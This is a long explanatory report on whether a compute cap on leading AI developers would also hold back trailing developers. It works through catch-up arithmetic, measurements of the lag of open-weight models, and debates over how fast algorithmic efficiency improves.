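# Whether capping frontier AI also limits what those behind can eventually reach

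## What a cap on frontier AI is meant to achieve

A frontier cap is a rule or agreement that stops the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) from going beyond a set level of computing power or capability. Its advocates want to keep the useful systems and prevent the ones that could replace people wholesale or escape human control. In practice, the cap would apply to a handful of companies, since hardly anyone else can pay for the largest systems. If those companies stop, will the universities, open-source projects, smaller companies and foreign laboratories behind them stop too, or will they eventually pass the point where the leaders halted?

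### Compute, the frontier and the developers behind it

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are made up of enormous sets of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers bit by bit until the network performs well. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the development of AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, but labels that figure speculative.

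Training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A trained model is also easy to copy, because it is a file, about a terabyte for the largest open models. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before a model is trained.

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers who build them. In 2026 these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which keep the weights of their best models private. A trailing actor is any developer behind them, and the term covers very unequal parties. A university group is one. So is the Chinese company Z.ai, which had a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026 according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and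 Innovation, tests AI models for the US government.)

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. Nobody can take back such a release, and users can remove the developer's safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute gives this as one reason for measuring the gap between open and closed models. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, defenders have no more time to prepare for misuse of that capability.

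### The tool level and Aguirre's ceiling

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes the level at which he would like AI to stay. He breaks artificial general intelligence (AGI) into autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system with all three at or above the level of the most capable people could replace people outright. He uses the term Tool AI for systems that lack this combination and stay under human control.

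In the *Engineering the future* chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre gives examples of systems with only one of the properties: an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (highly capable at Go, where it beat the best human players, but at nothing else). Systems with two of the properties can still be tools, though he expects managing them to take serious effort. He even allows general systems at human level, provided people keep the important decisions and there are guarantees on what the systems can do alone. Tools can therefore be quite capable. Aguirre thinks those comparable to the best systems of 2025 are probably manageable, and he would leave a large industry free to build them.

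In its chapter *How to not build AGI*, Keep the Future Human proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP on the computation behind any AI output, including training, and a separate limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. Aguirre roughly estimates that a thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips then in common use, perform 10²⁵ FLOP in several months. Reaching the ceiling in the same time would take a hundred thousand of them. No model had used that much computation when he wrote.

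He thinks governments could enforce this because one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. The chips could also carry locks that report their location or meter their use. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes that the US government first ask every company based in the country, doing business there or using chips made there to stop any run above the limit. It could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. An international agreement would come next, with an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

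Two of Aguirre's rules for counting compute directly affect those behind the frontier. When a developer distills a model, meaning trains it on the outputs of a stronger one, Aguirre would add the stronger model's training compute to the new model's total. A developer therefore could not stay under the cap by copying a model that exceeded it. But trial models that researchers train and then discard on their own judgment would not count, which leaves a lot of room for experiments.

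Aguirre expects the 10²⁷ compute ceiling to prevent runaway superintelligence, but he does not claim it would hold AI at the tool level. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Unless the ceiling were quite low, he thinks, it probably would not prevent an AGI powerful enough to do serious damage. For AGI below the ceiling, he relies on licensing and on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even when they are not at fault.

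### Three kinds of cap

People use the word "cap" for three different rules. Aguirre's is a compute ceiling under which any developer may train up to the limit but not beyond it. At first, this changes nothing for most trailing actors, because they are far below the limit. Leading companies that find better methods can still build better models with the same 10²⁷ operations, so the frontier keeps moving, though presumably more slowly. As chips get cheaper, smaller developers can afford training runs closer to the ceiling, and the leaders gradually lose their advantage of scale. The rule does not constrain countries that never join or anyone who hides enough chips.

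Suppose instead that a government orders a halt at three named laboratories. Every other developer could still train at any scale, including beyond the point where the three stopped. A second-rank American or Chinese company could buy the chips and carry on. Aguirre's plan would have a somewhat similar effect at first, since only a few companies could have come near its limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. But his limit, unlike a list of names, would also apply to the next company to reach it. Barnett's warning that a state that slows only its own developers risks falling behind its rivals applies most strongly to a halt at named laboratories.

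A freeze at a capability level would forbid anyone to build a system that can do more than a stated limit, however little compute it takes. In principle, it would bar trailing actors from overtaking the leaders, and better methods would not weaken the rule. But capability is hard to measure. An official can count the operations in a planned training run, but as Barnett points out, nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Scores on standard tests also translate poorly into levels of risk. A test can show that a model exceeds the limit only after the model exists, and there is no known way to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. Aguirre's licensing scheme sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, but its outright prohibition is based on the amount of compute.

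These differences change what "overtaking" could mean. If a cap applies only to named developers, a trailing developer can pass the leaders. If it applies to everyone, no law-abiding developer can use more compute than the leaders are allowed. The danger is then that many developers reach the capabilities the cap was meant to prevent while using far less compute than it permits.

### The two rival claims

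One view is that capping the frontier would also limit trailing developers, because they depend on the leaders' progress. The leaders pay for the large experiments that show what works. They also sell access to strong models, which others can query and distil, and sometimes they publish the weights. Even knowing that something is possible saves followers years of searching in the wrong places. On this view, if the frontier stopped advancing, followers would learn what they still could from the last frontier models, come close to matching them, and then stall.

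In its strongest form, the view seems to have no prominent defender in print, though parts of it do appear. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The news site The Decoder offered distillation as a possible reason in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If that is right, a distilled model would pick up much of what its teacher readily displays but fall short on the hardest work. However, a possible explanation for one model's weakness does not show that its makers could not improve without a teacher.

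The opposing view starts from falling costs. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Lennart Heim and Pilz give the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Cheaper chips and better methods together cut the cost from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a fall of more than 99%. If the cost of matching a frozen frontier falls in a similar way, developers with modest budgets will eventually reach it, and they will have no reason to stop there because the methods will keep improving.

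Heim and Pilz do not predict that followers would pass a capped leader. They do observe that where performance reaches a ceiling, leaders gain little from further efficiency and smaller actors catch up. Their example is software for reading handwritten digits, which has been above 99% accurate since the early 2000s. This is the closest case in their analysis to a halted leader, but nobody can read digits better than perfectly, so the ceiling stops followers too. A legal cap on the leader alone would not. Predicting that followers would pass the leader therefore also assumes that the cap does not bind them and that progress continues after the leader stops advancing.

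In a note to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre cites a study which found that the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. He concedes that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, a compute limit would not be useful for very long. At that rate, a job that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about five years, so a thousand H100s could do it in the time a hundred thousand need now. He proposes letting the international agency lower the limit as methods improve.

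Barnett also accepts that efficiency gains weaken a cap, and he thinks they would eventually defeat it, for instance if a single consumer graphics chip became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But he thinks governments could restrict the research that produces these gains, and that some such restrictions, along with close tracking of chips, would probably be necessary for any restraint meant to last more than a few months. Barnett and Aguirre both think that whether those behind overtake depends on what else governments are willing to restrict.

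### How far behind they are now

Recent measurements put leading open-weight models roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In July, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on cyber tasks only; its figure for models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months. On a broader set of tests, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older, and it put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Later figures show no clear trend towards zero. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks in October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December by the machine-learning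 researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. All these models come from well-funded companies, so we can infer little from the figures about how far behind a university group would be.

Epoch AI's data do not settle whether developers who are behind catch up through efficiency gains or by depending on the frontier, either. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch's index, and Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scores 148 on an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh as much. Moonshot may have needed less compute because its methods were better, or because it had GPT-5 and its rivals to learn from.

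The deeper difficulty is that these lags are all measured against a moving leader, and while the leader keeps moving, scores alone cannot show whether a follower depends on it. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month and a follower is 8 points, or four months, behind. The follower might gain 2 points a month through its own research. Or it might only learn from the leader, closing a quarter of the remaining gap each month. A quarter of 8 is 2, so it would still gain 2 points a month and stay four months behind.

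Now suppose the leader stops. The independent follower catches up in four months and keeps improving. The dependent follower gains 2 points in the first month, 1.5 in the second and a little over 1 in the third, approaching the leader's level but never exceeding it. Real trailing developers presumably do some of their own research and some copying, and we can't tell the proportions from the lag.

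The persistent lag between leading AI developers and their followers doesn't show that the followers depend on the leaders. As Heim and Pilz explain, efficiency gains make old capabilities cheaper for followers but also let leaders do more with their larger budgets, so leaders can stay ahead even of followers who could advance alone. A short lag doesn't show that followers are independent either, because copying the leaders also shortens it.

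## The arithmetic of overtaking a frozen leader

Followers may be able to keep improving without the leader, by working out better methods themselves or reading about them, and by buying chips like anyone else. If so, whether they overtake a leader that has stopped depends on how far behind they start and how quickly the results of a given training budget improve.

### Why leaders normally stay ahead

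*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) splits the path from money to capability into two steps. A developer spends i dollars on training and gets b = fₕ(i) operations, where fₕ depends on the price of chips. Those operations produce a model with performance p = fₐ(b), where fₐ depends on the methods used. Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and methods improve.

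A given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect), and a given budget achieves more (the performance effect). In an example from Pilz and his co-authors, a large investor is the first to build a model with "Capability X". A company with a moderate budget follows, and eventually an individual can afford it too, but by then the large investor has models far beyond X. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from the same technique.

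Spending is constant in that example, but actual leaders have raised theirs. Pilz and colleagues cite training costs of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a follower's budget stays flat and chips give it 30% more computation per dollar each year, its compute as a fraction of the leader's falls by a factor of almost four annually.

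If the leader is frozen, its best model stays as good as it was on the day of the halt, while every other developer's budget keeps buying more capability. The freeze removes the performance effect only for the leader. Pilz and colleagues come closest to this case when they discuss a coordinated pause among frontier developers. They expect such a pause to work only while few actors can reach the dangerous capability, and the access effect steadily increases that number.

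Their model implies only that a given budget achieves more next year than this year. That doesn't guarantee that anyone overtakes, because a quantity can rise every year without ever reaching a particular level (½, ¾, ⅞ and so on never reach 1). We need rates to work out whether and when a follower draws level.

### How long it takes

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a new method achieves with one operation what used to take three, then 10²⁴ FLOP count as 3 × 10²⁴. Let K be the leader's training compute divided by the follower's on the day of the freeze, when both use equally good methods. Three things then increase the follower's effective compute each year: better methods, by a factor gₐ; more computation per dollar, by a factor gₕ; and higher spending, by a factor gᵢ. After T years they have multiplied it by (gₐ × gₕ × gᵢ)ᵀ. The follower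 draws level when this equals K, which gives

T = ln K / ln(gₐ × gₕ × gᵢ)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the frontier is frozen at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was the largest known training run in September 2025 and is still the largest listed in Epoch AI's 2026 summary. The follower has an assumed budget of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two-thirds of Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5. The leader's compute is then about 132 times the follower's (K ≈ 132). *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) provides the rate of hardware improvement, and spending is assumed to stay flat. If methods improve threefold a year, the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 each year. It reaches 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, 5.8 × 10²⁵ after two and 2.3 × 10²⁶ after three, and passes the frozen leader about seven months into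 the fourth year.

The table gives the years until the follower draws level under other assumptions.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Hardware 1.3×, flat spending | Hardware 1.49×, flat spending | Hardware 1.3×, spending doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3× | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1.2× | 11 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| None | 19 | 12 | 5.1 |

The 1.49 is a newer figure from Epoch AI for the performance that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought since 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the improvement in methods at several times a year, possibly ten times or more, with great uncertainty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates recent catch-up progress at 16 to 60 times a year, which would shorten the wait to between one and two years. The two lowest rows describe a world where research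 on methods has almost or entirely stopped.

In the 3.6-year case, better methods multiply the follower's effective compute by 51, while cheaper chips multiply it by only 2.6. The follower can therefore match the leader with a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of what the leader used. An inspector looking for training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would miss it.

T grows with the logarithm of K, so a much larger initial gap makes the wait only moderately longer. At growth of 3.9 times a year, doubling the gap delays the follower by six months. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a training budget of $1,000 as its example of modest means, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the prices it assumes. A developer with that budget has 38,000 times less compute than the follower above but takes only about three times as long to draw level, a little over 11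 years. When only hardware improves, each doubling of the gap adds more than two and a half years. Disagreements about whether followers would overtake soon are therefore mostly about growth rates, especially how fast methods improve. A factor-of-two error in a developer's training compute matters little by comparison.

A halted leader could also regain its lead quickly. Suppose it keeps its chips, keeps up with others' methods and gets permission to resume on the day the follower catches up. A training run at its old scale would again use about 51 times the follower's effective compute. The follower's lead would last only the months the old leader needs to train a new model.

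### Where the example could go wrong

The calculation assumes, for convenience, that the leader and the follower start with equal methods. Pilz and colleagues observe that frontier developers publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but said almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader's secret methods make each operation worth three of the follower's, the true gap is three times K. At a growth rate of 3.9 times a year, the follower needs about ten more months to close it. Only a much larger advantage from secret methods would change the answer much, unless secrecy also slows the improvement of the follower's own methods, which would hold the follower back every year.

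Which compute to count is also debatable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, with 9.6% spent on final training runs of released models. MiniMax, a Chinese company, spent $141 million over a slightly later twelve months, 22.6% of it on final runs. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on all research compute. If a follower has to pay for the failed experiments as well as the final model, 35 is the better measure of the gap. With compute growing 3.9 times a year, the follower would then need 2.6 years to draw level instead of 2. These are ratios of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the ratios of computing operations performed could differ.

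The assumption that effective compute alone determines capability is less reliable. Pilz and colleagues note that large training runs are difficult to engineer and that having the chips does not guarantee a good model. They also distinguish performance, which rises smoothly, from capabilities such as writing working code, which may appear abruptly. The largest training run also does not necessarily produce the best model. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the frontier is frozen at GPT-5 instead of Grok 4, K falls from 132 to 17 and the follower needs about 2.1 years instead of 3.6. This choice changes the result more than a threefold advantage in secret methods would.

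The formula also assumes that each growth factor stays constant throughout the catch-up period. This may be harmless over two or three years, but it is a bold assumption over 19 years, particularly for hardware.

### A ceiling that binds everyone

Under Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the leader can still improve its methods, so its effective compute grows by a factor of gₐ a year. The follower's grows by gₐ × gₕ × gᵢ a year until its training runs reach the ceiling. Better methods help both equally and cancel out, so the gap closes only as fast as the follower adds operations to its training runs. Closing it takes ln K / ln(gₕ × gᵢ) years.

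With the same follower and a leader already at 10²⁷ FLOP, K is 263. If the follower's spending stays flat and hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, it takes 21 years to reach the ceiling. If it doubles its spending every year, it takes just under six. Spending cannot take it past the leader in either case.

Better methods are then the only legal way to overtake the leader. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes why developers short of compute might be good at finding them. These developers have strong reasons to try risky methods that could save a lot of compute, whereas a failed attempt wastes far more in a very large training run. Such a developer can still overtake the leader under a shared ceiling, but its advantage in methods has to be larger than the remaining gap in compute.

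Meanwhile, everyone's capability rises as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after ten years a training run at the ceiling will match one that would have needed about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP when the ceiling took effect, a 59,000-fold gain. If they improve by a factor of 1.2 a year, the gain over the decade is only about sixfold. Barnett (2025) thinks compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If he is right, we should expect a gain closer to 59,000-fold, and a fixed ceiling gives little assurance about capability after ten years.

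A ceiling also doesn't delay the follower's arrival at the old frontier. In the example with threefold progress, the follower can match a 2025 model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after 3.6 years, whether the leader has halted or kept improving under the ceiling. The ceiling is clearly better than a halt at named companies for a government that worries about falling behind a rival, because its own leaders stay ahead for longer. But it provides no extra time if the government fears what anyone could do with a model of that level. If the government forbids everyone to exceed a level of capability, T is the time until the follower could break the rule on its existing budget, and enforcement has to reach that follower by then.

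### Followers and a leader that keeps growing

Gundlach and colleagues argue that followers would nearly catch up even without a cap. They compare a leader whose spending grows exponentially with a developer whose budget never rises, and they call the latter's models "meek". Their measure is loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text. They relate it to effective compute by

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

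No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by 30%, so the absolute improvement gets smaller every time.

Both developers begin with $1,000. Each year, methods improve 2.8-fold and hardware 1.4-fold for both, but the leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold. The difference in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the follower, but the difference has shrunk because both losses are approaching 1.7 and the leader has little left to gain.

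How long the leader's advantage keeps growing depends on the assumed relation between compute and loss. Using an older estimate of that relation, Gundlach and his co-authors put the peak at about ten years. In their data on actual models, cheap commercial models had been converging with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but that comparison holds fixed the price of running a model rather than the cost of training it. When they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since such models can go beyond predicting human text.

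A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues narrowed the claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends on the measure. It calls a measure "meek" if the difference between two developers always shrinks to zero in the long run, however much faster one's effective compute grows, and "mighty" otherwise. Any measure with an upper limit is meek. On a test marked out of 100, for example, both developers eventually approach the same top score. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if, apart from some irregular cases, it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Going from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP raises that double logarithm only from 3.8 to 4.5. Almost any unbounded measure worth caring about will grow faster, and on such measures the leader keeps an advantage forever.

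The same improvement can look small on one measure and large on another. If a task has many steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, it has the same chance of completing about 690 steps, or a task ten times as long.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from METR, an organisation that measures the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take people. They assume that the leader's task length doubles every seven months, METR's long-run trend, and that leader and follower are level when GPT-4 comes out in March 2023. The leader's spending then grows threefold a year. (According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute in late 2026 was growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic.)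 Without that spending growth, the follower moves along the same path at 55% of the speed.

Fogelson et al. estimate that after five years the leader can complete 37-hour tasks half the time, and the follower 2.6-hour tasks. After ten years, the figures are about 14,000 hours and 67 hours. But on one-hour tasks, the leader's success rate is 27 percentage points higher after five years and less than 3 points higher after ten. They present the curves as stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and the ten-year numbers in particular should not be taken as predictions. Still, two people could look at the same models and reasonably disagree about whether followers are catching up, depending on whether they compare task lengths or success rates.

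### Why a freeze closes both kinds of gap

On unbounded measures, the leader has a lasting advantage because its effective compute keeps growing faster than the follower's. A frozen leader's effective compute stays fixed, so its score on any measure does too. Assuming as before that effective compute determines capability, a follower that reaches the same amount gets the same score, and one that exceeds it does at least as well.

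If the leader in the example above is frozen at the end of the fifth year, it can complete 37-hour tasks and the follower can complete 2.6-hour ones. The follower's task length doubles about every 13 months. It needs a little under four doublings to catch up, which takes about four years, and it then overtakes the leader. Had the leader continued for those four years, it would have been able to complete tasks thousands of hours longer than the follower could.

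Fogelson and colleagues argue that restricting chip exports to a rival can preserve a lasting lead where unbounded performance matters, but only delays the rival where a fixed level is enough. Their argument applies to a leader that keeps advancing. If a country restricts its rivals' chips and also halts its own leading companies, it only delays its rivals in both cases, provided their effective compute keeps growing.

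The type of measure does affect what happens after the follower overtakes. On a test with a top score, the follower can't get far ahead of a leader that was already close to the top, but on task length its advantage grows every year. For some dangers, though, being far ahead adds little to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Most of the harm may become possible once a model crosses that threshold. The important questions for a cap are then when the first unrestricted developer reaches the threshold and how many others follow.

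The follower catches up only if its growth continues long enough to close the whole gap. Suppose its effective compute grows 3.9-fold in the first year, and each later year's growth factor is the square root of the one before (3.9, then 1.97, then 1.41). Its effective compute would keep growing every year, but the total gain would never exceed a factor of 3.9², or about 15. If it started 132 times behind, it would never exceed about a ninth of the frozen leader's effective compute.

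## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

The date of overtaking depends mainly on how quickly methods improve. Most published estimates of this rate for language models lie between threefold and sixtyfold a year. They vary partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured two different things.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Suppose a company trains the first model at some level of capability with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later somebody else reaches the same level with 10²⁵. That tenfold fall in compute is catch-up progress. Frontier progress is how much more capable a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be a year later through better methods alone.

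On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, a better method moves the line to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the saving in compute, and the vertical distance is the gain in capability. If the lines are parallel, we can work out either distance from the other. We can't do this when a method helps large models more than small ones, or when the saving comes from copying an existing model. As Epoch AI observes, distilling the best existing model reduces the compute needed to match its capability but doesn't help exceed it.

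If the frontier is frozen, catch-up progress determines how soon others reach it, and how far they then go beyond it depends on frontier progress. If the fall in required compute came entirely from copying, a follower might catch up within a year or two but would then advance only as fast as its compute grew.

Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress, because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well the methods of 2020 would have performed with the compute of 2026, and nobody ran that experiment. Researchers usually extrapolate instead from several models of different sizes built with the same recipe.

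### A line through the cheapest models

The direct way to measure catch-up progress is to choose a test score and list every model that has reached it, with its release date and training compute. The next step is to keep only the earliest model and each later one that used less compute than every model before it, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. If the line drops by one unit a year in base-10 logarithms, the compute needed for that score is falling tenfold a year. The last step is to repeat this for other scores and combine the slopes.

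Aaron Scher used this method in the December 2025 MIRI analysis that gave the range of 16 to 60 times a year mentioned above. He took Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The models' scores came from the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis then calculated as an average of ten tests. Scher drew a line at every fifth point of the index and got twelve usable slopes. The line with the most models had eight, and three lines had only two.

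The median slope corresponds to a 16-fold fall a year. Scher also averaged the slopes using weights he chose by judgement, which gave a 57-fold fall. Much of the difference comes from the line fitted at an index score of 45, which implies a 30,000-fold fall a year. Without that line, the same weights give about 25-fold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. Scher points out that methods didn't improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Epoch AI gives a similar example, in which GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 about a month after its release with a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would compound to an absurd 5¹²-fold fall, or more than 200 million-fold.

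Scher checked his result against two Alibaba models. He estimates that Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The newer model also scored higher. That is an 11-fold reduction in compute, or about 47-fold over a full year at the same rate. He chose the pair partly because both models were unusually capable for their compute, so the comparison reflects the most efficient developers rather than typical ones.

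After taking other people's estimates into account, Scher estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Shah's objections and his forecast

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, challenged the analysis. He first attributed its results to the inclusion of Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which many people think used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods. He argued that catching up with such a model is different from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that the two models weren't the main cause.

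Shah's complaint about unstable slopes has held up better. Across the versions of Scher's analysis, the yearly fall in required compute ranges from 1.15-fold to more than 10¹⁶-fold, and Shah thought a method this sensitive to minor choices was unreliable. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to distrust any particular number, but that even the low results were generally above the threefold rate he had believed before. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that catch-up progress is faster than threefold a year, but it does little to support the figure of 60.

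Shah also noted that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, and that test questions leak into training data. Both make later models that use less compute look better than they are, so the compute needed appears to fall faster than it does. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. But Shah thought threefold was too low for catch-up progress. He considered a 16- to 26-fold annual fall in the compute needed to match a benchmark score reasonable, or perhaps slightly high.

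Shah and Scher ended with forecasts based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. Each predicted the least training compute with which a model would score 65 by 29 September 2026. Shah predicted around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10²³, with an interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. These are falls of about 13-fold and 20-fold in one year, a small disagreement given how uncertain both were.

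The deadline has passed, but the forecast can't be judged because the index has changed, and a score of 65 no longer means what it did when Shah made the forecast. Version 4.0 replaced some of the component tests, and the top model, GPT-5.2, scored only 51 on it, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's own score had dropped to 32.9 by April 2026, according to the Artificial Analysis figures in Design for Online's *DeepSeek* listing. Raschka notes that the index has since been updated to version 5.0.

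One could instead look for the model trained with the least compute that matches V3.2-Exp on another scale, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where V3.2-Exp scores 144 according to its *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page. That would be a different forecast from Shah's. It would also require good estimates of training compute for the small models of 2026, and developers often don't publish enough to make them.

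### Regressing capability on compute and date

The other method fits an equation to many models at once, including the inefficient ones. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Their equation for a model's error in predicting text is

L = E + A e^(−at) / N^α + B e^(−bt) / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the number of years since a starting date. E is the error that no model can remove. As t increases, the other two terms shrink even if N and D stay the same, and this shrinkage stands for better methods. The fitted values then show how much less compute a later model needs for the same error.

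*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually rounded to three. The interval corresponds to between 1.8- and 6.3-fold a year, close to the 2- to 6-fold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to Epoch AI, the 95% interval widens to between 1.5- and 64-fold a year with updated data. These estimates cover pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, which later turns the model into an assistant or teaches it to reason.

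Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction error. Old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard, so they first put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Each generation has four models of different sizes built to the same recipe, which separates the effect of compute from that of methods. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

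The estimated rate depends heavily on k. It is fourfold a year using only the LLaMA 2 models and twentyfold using only the LLaMA 3.1 models, and the 95% intervals across the three generations run from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also drew lines through the models that used the least compute and got a median of about 10 and a range of 2 to 400. They considered this method less reliable than the regression. Scher disagreed because their value of k came from only twelve models.

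Their equation also gives an estimate that better methods raise frontier capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale when training compute is held fixed, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier rose by 0.55 points a year while compute was also growing.

A much larger dataset comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. It contains 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. If y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for lucky guesses, their equation is

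ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

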